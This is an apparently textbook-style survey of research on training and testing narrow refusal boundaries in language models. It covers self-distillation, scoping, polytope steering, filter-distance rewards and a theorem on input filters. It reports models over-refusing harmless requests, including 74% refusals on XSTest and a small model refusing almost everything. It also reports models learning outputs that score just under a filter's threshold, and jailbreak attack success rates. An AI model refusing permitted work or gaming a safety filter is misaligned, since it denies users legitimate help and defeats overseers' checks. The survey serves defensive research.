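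Developers often compare texts by their *embeddings* instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and two texts count as similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction. But embeddings also reflect topic and style, so two requests that need opposite answers may be close together. The distances, and therefore the measured width of a region, also depend on the embedding model.

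The specification is also hard to make precise, because the rule is written in words. "Do not campaign" leaves open whether the assistant may list the mayor's achievements. An existing safety filter may encode a different rule. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that the election category of Llama Guard 3, a model that labels unsafe content, covers false information about how elections work but not persuasion. An assistant could match that filter's decisions on every request and still break the council's rule. In practice, labelled examples take the place of a formal specification, and another language model often supplies the labels.

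### Training on both sides of the boundary

López-Ávila and colleagues train a model mostly on its own outputs, a method called *self-distillation*:

1. A generator writes political requests that the model should refuse, with varied topics, styles and lengths.
2. The model receives each request with an added instruction to refuse. A separate classifier checks whether the response is a refusal.
3. Training teaches the model to give the same refusal without the added instruction.
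4. On requests that the model should answer, training keeps its predictions close to those of the original model.

For step 4, the loss at each position in the text is

$$\sum_v p_0(v)\,\ln\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)},$$

where $p_0(v)$ is the original model's probability for token $v$ and $p_\theta(v)$ is the new model's. The loss is zero when the two models agree. This protects good answers that the original model already gave, but it can't correct a harmless request that the original model wrongly refused.

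With one attempt per request, step 2 produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 requests, about 20% of the total. Leaving these requests out would remove examples where the model is least likely to refuse, which may be the most important ones to include. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79.

Training on refusals alone made Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, refuse far too often. Its refusal rate on the targeted political requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and its average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. Those two results did not reveal that the model also refused 74% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 2% before training.

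To reduce wrongful refusals, López-Ávila and colleagues added 4,986 harmless counterparts of the forbidden requests, on the same topics, to the training data. In tests on 1,539 new pairs, wrongful refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

Wrongful refusals fell from 507 to 64, but the number of forbidden requests that the model failed to refuse rose from 125 to 189. The change therefore prevented about seven wrongful refusals for each additional missed refusal. That is worthwhile for the council's assistant, but not where one missed refusal does more damage than seven wrongful ones.

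The test pairs came from an earlier version of the same generator, and López-Ávila and colleagues had not fully checked them for near-duplicates of the training data. The experiment also covers only one topic and one model. It is good evidence that harmless counterparts move the boundary in the intended direction, but weaker evidence of how much the improvement would extend to requests from real users.

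### Choosing a small training set

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, also train on both kinds of request, but don't match them in pairs. Their data set has only 2,400 examples, half of them harmful requests with safe responses and half harmless requests that sound dangerous.

They choose the harmful half with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks down a language model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can interpret some of these features, such as one for financial fraud. A feature counts as safety-related if it is active in a larger share of harmful prompts than of ordinary ones. The program then repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new safety-related features per word. Each feature counts only once, however common it is, so unusual kinds of harm are more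 likely to be included. In a separate comparison using 1,200 harmful prompts, this method led to unsafe responses in 8.9% of cases on average across six tests, compared with 13.1% for random selection.

For the harmless half, one model rewrites a prompt until a safety filter flags it. Another model then checks whether the prompt is still harmless and sends it back for changes if it isn't.

The table shows average results for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and no earlier safety training. TRIDENT-Edge and WildJailbreak are older training sets.

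| Training data | Examples | Unsafe responses | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Harmful requests only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless but alarming requests only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, harmful requests only | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, both kinds | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

Li and colleagues' small mixed set led to fewer unsafe responses and fewer wrongful refusals than WildJailbreak, which is over 100 times larger. On a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, the rates were 9.7% and 15.9% with their set, against 10.1% and 28.5% with WildJailbreak. The harmful-only sets produced the fewest unsafe responses, so the advantage of the mixed set is a better balance between the two errors.

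These averages come from broad collections of requests, so they don't measure how a model separates two requests that differ by a word. The data may also contain conflicting labels. When an annotator checked 200 of the examples labeled harmless, 9% failed because they either were harmful or posed no apparent risk.

### Measuring whether refusals survive rewording

If a model answers one wording of a request, it should also answer other wordings with the same meaning. Its overall refusal rate can't show whether it does, because a model that refuses 5% of harmless prompts might refuse every wording of a few requests or one wording of many.

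In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a test from 2,000 harmless but risky-sounding prompts, with five rewordings of each. They kept a rewording if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original's and the two texts were not almost identical. This left about 10,700 prompts.

For each refused prompt $r$, their program finds the five most similar prompts that the model answered. It compares $r$ with each answered prompt $a$ using the score

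$$0.4\,\text{drift}(a,r) + 0.1\,\text{shift}(a,r) + 0.5\,\text{contrast}(a,r).$$

*Drift* is the average difference between the embeddings of corresponding tokens. *Shift* is the average difference in the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens. *Contrast* is the difference in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Three summary figures follow from the scores:

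- The *confusion index* is the average score over all refused prompts and their neighbours.
- The *confusion rate* is the share of refused prompts with an average score of at least 0.75.
- The *confusion depth* is the standard deviation of these average scores.

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500. Their confusion rates were 40.9% (about 204 prompts) and 0.4% (2 prompts), but their average confusion indices were much closer, at 0.737 and 0.670. The cut-off of 0.75 is just above Mistral's average and more than two standard deviations above Qwen's, so a moderate difference in the index becomes a hundredfold difference in the rate.

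A more basic problem is that the score rises as two prompts become less alike, so a high value may mean that the answered prompts were not close rewordings at all. The program searches all the answered prompts for neighbours, with no minimum similarity. Llama 2 13B refused 62% of the prompts, which left fewer possible neighbours and may be part of the reason for its confusion rate of 50%. The similarity requirement for rewordings is also loose. A cosine of 0.60 allows an angle of 53 degrees between two embeddings, so a request for a summary and a request for a defence might well pass as rewordings of each other.

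A more direct measure would be the share of prompt groups in which a model answers some wordings and refuses others, after people have checked that the wordings in each group mean the same thing. For a narrow region, the test also needs groups of requests that the model should refuse. Anonto and colleagues include only prompts meant to be harmless, so a model that answered everything would have no refusals to count.

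### Models that should answer only one kind of request

Some assistants need to answer only a narrow set of requests and decline everything else. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) calls this *scoping* and compares six ways to do it. In one test, Mistral 7B was allowed to do six kinds of language task, including summarising texts and judging whether a review was positive. Its training examples of requests to decline were maths problems and program-execution tasks. The requests to decline that it had not seen in training were general questions and instructions, such as asking for a recipe.

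| Method | Permitted requests declined | Off-topic requests declined, types seen in training | Off-topic requests declined, unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

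Fine-tuning did well on familiar requests but badly on new ones, because the model had learned to decline maths and programming tasks rather than everything outside the permitted domain. The *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal states to predict whether the model should answer, did much better on new requests but declined nearly a fifth of the permitted ones. *Circuit breakers* keep the internal states for permitted requests close to their original values and push the states for other requests towards right angles with their original values, which disrupts the output.

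Some of the general instructions may have resembled permitted tasks, so declining all of them was not necessarily the right target. The comparison also varied with the data. When the permitted tasks were maths and program execution instead, the fine-tuned model declined 52% of unseen types. The probe declined 93% of unseen types and 4% of permitted requests.

Yunis and colleagues found that the variety of off-topic examples mattered more than their number. Most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples, and fine-tuning improved greatly as the training data covered more kinds of off-topic requests.

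López-Ávila and colleagues (2026) found the opposite failure, in which training only on refusals made the model refuse harmless requests on other topics. One likely reason for the difference is that Yunis and colleagues also trained on permitted requests, which showed the model when to keep answering. XSTest prompts also sound dangerous, whereas a request for a recipe looks nothing like a maths problem. Refusal examples alone therefore don't determine where refusals will stop. Training also needs examples of requests to answer, and a test needs kinds of request that were absent from the training data.

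### When training examples are close in the wrong ways

A new request can resemble many training examples without being close to any of them in the respect that determines the correct answer. Suppose the council's training data covers every local topic in many styles and lengths, but contains only neutral summaries and openly partisan leaflets. A request for talking points to help the mayor's supporters resembles this data in topic, style and length, but its purpose lies between that of the summaries and that of the leaflets.

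A simplified calculation shows why overall similarity can hide such a gap. Suppose 100 numbers describe each request. One represents its purpose, with −1 for information and +1 for advocacy. The other 99 describe topic and wording, and vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated requests with the same purpose are typically $\sqrt{2\times 99} \approx 14.07$ apart. If their purposes are opposite, the distance is $\sqrt{198+4} \approx 14.21$, only 1% more, so purpose would have little effect on which training examples a nearest-neighbor search returns.

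In a matched pair, the other 99 numbers are nearly the same, so the two requests are about 2 apart and differ almost entirely in purpose. A model has to use purpose to fit both labels. This may explain why fewer than 5,000 harmless counterparts had such a large effect in the work by López-Ávila and colleagues.

The argument has limits because a trained model doesn't treat all features equally and may already have learned that purpose matters. A pair can also teach the wrong distinction. If every forbidden request contains the word "defence", the model may learn to refuse any request containing that word, including a question about the defence budget.

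The hardest problem is knowing which features matter before something goes wrong. Covering every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten features with three values each have 59,049 combinations. Pairs of examples that differ in one feature reduce the work, but someone has to choose the feature. A random hold-out set won't reveal a bad choice, because it has the same gaps as the training data. Holding out a whole type of request, as Yunis and colleagues did, is a better test.

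### A polytope of safe internal states

Rather than measuring distances between texts, Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, define a safe region inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called its internal state. A small added network turns one layer's state into a list of features $\tilde f$. The state counts as safe if it satisfies $K$ linear inequalities:

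$$\phi_k^\top \tilde f \le \xi_k \qquad\text{for } k = 1,\dots,K.$$

Each inequality rules out one side of a flat surface, and together they define a polytope. Training on labelled examples adjusts the vectors $\phi_k$, the thresholds $\xi_k$ and the added network, so that safe examples satisfy every inequality and unsafe examples violate at least one.

When the model generates text, the program checks the state before each new token. If the state $h_0$ is outside the polytope, the program looks for the closest state $h$ inside it:

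$$\min_h \|h-h_0\|_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi_k^\top \tilde f(h) \le \xi_k \text{ for every } k.$$

The model then continues from $h$. Its weights stay the same, and states that are already inside the polytope don't change.

Chen and colleagues trained this method on examples of the three attacks that worked best on each model, then tested it against nine kinds of attack. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama 2 7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral 8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2 1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely changed. On all three models, an ordinary neural network classified safe and unsafe states more accurately than the polytope did, but it gave weaker protection when used for steering. A method's accuracy at recognising unsafe states is therefore a poor guide to how well it can correct them.

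A polytope might seem unable to exclude a narrow region, because it is always convex. If a forbidden band runs between two permitted areas, no convex set can contain both areas and leave out the band. The added network removes this limit because it contains ReLU units. With the features $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$, the single inequality

$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) \le -\frac{w}{2}$$

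excludes the inside of a band of width $w$ and permits both sides. The safe set is convex in the features but not in the original states. On Ministral 8B, attacks succeeded 51.5% of the time without the added network and 1.7% with it, although Chen and colleagues introduced it mainly to separate different kinds of harm.

These results don't show that the method can learn a thin region. Training used successful and failed attacks, not pairs of nearly identical requests, and MMLU contains few questions close to a refusal boundary. Steering also made Ministral 8B produce incoherent text under many attacks, which stops them but is not a useful refusal. The program solves the minimisation only approximately, so a corrected state may not satisfy every inequality. Even an exact solution would only guarantee that the state is inside the learned polytope, not that the resulting text is safe.

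### Rewarding outputs far from a filter's boundary

Many deployed systems pair a language model with a filter that gives each output a score $t$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. The filter blocks the output if $t$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. If developers train the model only to get past the filter, it can learn to produce outputs that score just below $\tau$, where the filter is most likely to be wrong.

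Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, instead reward the model for staying away from the threshold. They assume that the value of showing an output never rises with its score, that the value of blocking it never falls, and that the two values are equal at $\tau$. If the filter always makes the better choice, the system's value is lowest at $\tau$.

For example, suppose the score $t$ is the true probability that an output is unsafe. Showing a safe output is worth 1, showing an unsafe one is worth −1, and blocking either is worth 0. The expected value of showing the output is $1-2t$, so blocking is better when $t > 0.5$. The system's expected value falls from 1 at $t=0$ to 0 at $t=0.5$, then stays at 0.

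The reward in their main experiment was

$$R = u + |t - 0.5|,$$

where $u$ is a separate score for the quality of the answer. The second term is equally large at $t=0$ and $t=1$, although in the example an output that is clearly safe is worth 1 and one that is clearly unsafe is worth nothing. The quality score has to supply that difference.

They trained four models on 7,880 prompts, including ordinary instructions, harmful questions and attempts to get around safety training. Another language model then scored the combined system for harmfulness and, on a scale from 1 to 4, for helpfulness. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average harmfulness fell from 0.19 to 0.04 after training, while helpfulness stayed about the same, going from 2.72 to 2.75. Harmfulness fell for all four models, and none had a statistically significant loss of helpfulness. Each result comes from a single training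 run with outputs of at most 96 tokens.

Without the quality score, the larger models still did well, but the smallest one began to refuse almost everything. Its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. A refusal is clearly safe, so it earns nearly the full reward for distance from the threshold.

This method makes the model produce fewer outputs near the filter's boundary but leaves the boundary unchanged. The filter would make the same errors on borderline outputs from a different model. The reward may also discourage useful borderline outputs. For example, an accurate account of a heated debate might score 0.48 because it quotes the speakers, and the reward would favour a blander account that scores 0.1.

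The method does not help where the filter has lost a narrow region completely. The filter would score forbidden outputs in that region as safe, far from the threshold, and training would reward them. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that training could increase outputs on which the filter is confident but wrong. Their experiment with weaker filters also shows that the results depend heavily on the filter. With the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but helpfulness also fell, from 2.99 to 2.10.

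### A theorem about input filters

A filter can also act on the request before the model receives it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on filters that rewrite requests. They checked the proof with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

Let $X$ be the space of possible prompts, and let $f(x)$ measure how unsafe the model's response to prompt $x$ is. A prompt is safe if $f(x)$ is below a threshold $\tau$ and unsafe if it is above. The filter $D$ replaces each prompt $x$ with another prompt $D(x)$. The theorem assumes the following:

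- $X$ is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece, and any two different points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap.
- $f$ and $D$ are continuous, so small changes in a prompt cause only small changes in its score and its replacement.
- Some prompts are safe and some are unsafe.
- The filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so $D(x)=x$ whenever $f(x)<\tau$.

Then at least one borderline prompt $z$ has $f(z)=\tau$ and $D(z)=z$. Because the filter leaves $z$ unchanged, it can't bring every score below the threshold.

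The proof uses a sequence of safe prompts that approaches a point $z$ outside the safe set. Such a sequence exists because $X$ is connected, so the safe set can't contain its whole edge. The scores along the sequence are below $\tau$, so by continuity $f(z)$ is at most $\tau$. Since $z$ isn't safe, $f(z)$ is also at least $\tau$, so $f(z) = \tau$. The filter leaves every prompt in the sequence unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves $z$ unchanged.

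On the interval from 0 to 1, with $f(x)=x$ and $\tau=0.5$, any filter that meets the theorem's assumptions must leave 0.5 unchanged. One such filter, $D(x)=\min(x,0.5)$, never lets a score exceed 0.5, so the theorem doesn't imply that a clearly unsafe prompt must get through. Bhatt and colleagues note that the result is harmless if responses exactly at the threshold are acceptable, which a developer can arrange by setting the threshold with some margin.

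The limit still applies if the filter slightly rewords safe prompts. If the filter changes each safe prompt's score by at most $\varepsilon$, some borderline prompt still scores at least $\tau-\varepsilon$ after filtering.

### Discrete text and filters that reject

Real prompts are sequences of tokens, and no prompt lies halfway between "summary" and "defence". Prompts therefore form a set of separate points, which is not connected, so the theorem doesn't apply. For example, if there are only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, a filter can replace the unsafe one with the safe one and leave the safe one unchanged.

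Bhatt and colleagues respond that any finite set of observed scores fits some continuous function on a connected space. That is true, but the point where the function is borderline may not correspond to any text. If only two prompts exist, with scores of 0.4 and 0.6, a continuous curve between them passes through 0.5, but no user can send a prompt with that score.

They also prove a result for finite sets that doesn't require continuity. Suppose a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and replaces an unsafe prompt $u$ with a safe prompt $s$. Then $u$ and $s$ both become $s$, so a filter that makes every prompt safe must merge some different prompts. For the council's assistant, this could mean turning a request for a defence of the speech into a request for a summary. The filter is working as intended when it merges requests like this, but the original request can't be recovered from its output,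 so any check for misuse has to happen before the filter.

Filters that may reject a prompt are also outside the theorem. Such a filter can return either an ordinary prompt or a separate outcome, "blocked". A continuous function on a connected space can't jump between the two, so a filter that blocks some prompts and passes others can't be continuous. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude such filters, along with output filters, safety training and human review. Many deployed filters block requests, so the theorem does not show that filtering in general must fail.

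The theorem also depends on the assumption that safe prompts stay unchanged. Without it, a filter could be continuous and completely safe by replacing every prompt with the same harmless question, but it would be useless. For an ordinary blocking filter, the practical difficulty is telling permitted requests from forbidden ones, and the theorem doesn't address classification errors.

### What formal guarantees cover

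Verifiers can prove properties of some text classifiers, but the proofs don't cover the whole language system. In the 2026 verification competition, for example, the proofs for sentence classifiers don't cover the language model that turns each sentence into numbers.

A developer can verify a deterministic classifier on a finite list of prompts by running it on every one. But the list grows quickly with the number of words that can vary. If ten words in a prompt each have five acceptable choices, there are about 9.8 million versions, and checking them all at 1,000 per second takes less than three hours. With 20 such words, checking every version at the same rate would take about 3,000 years.

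Bounds could cover many versions at once by enclosing the embeddings of each word's alternatives in a box. Like the boxes in the competition, these would include points that match no real text. A proof would also cover only the listed substitutions, so it would not cover "What did the mayor say when the candidates debated?", which isn't a word-for-word substitution for the request for a summary. The list of alternatives for "summary" must not include "defence".

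None of these training and steering methods comes with a proof that a model will put every wording on the correct side of its refusal boundary. Chen and colleagues note that existing theory on learning polytopes relies on strong assumptions that are hard to check. Even if a verifier could handle a full language model, someone would still have to define which texts count as advocacy.
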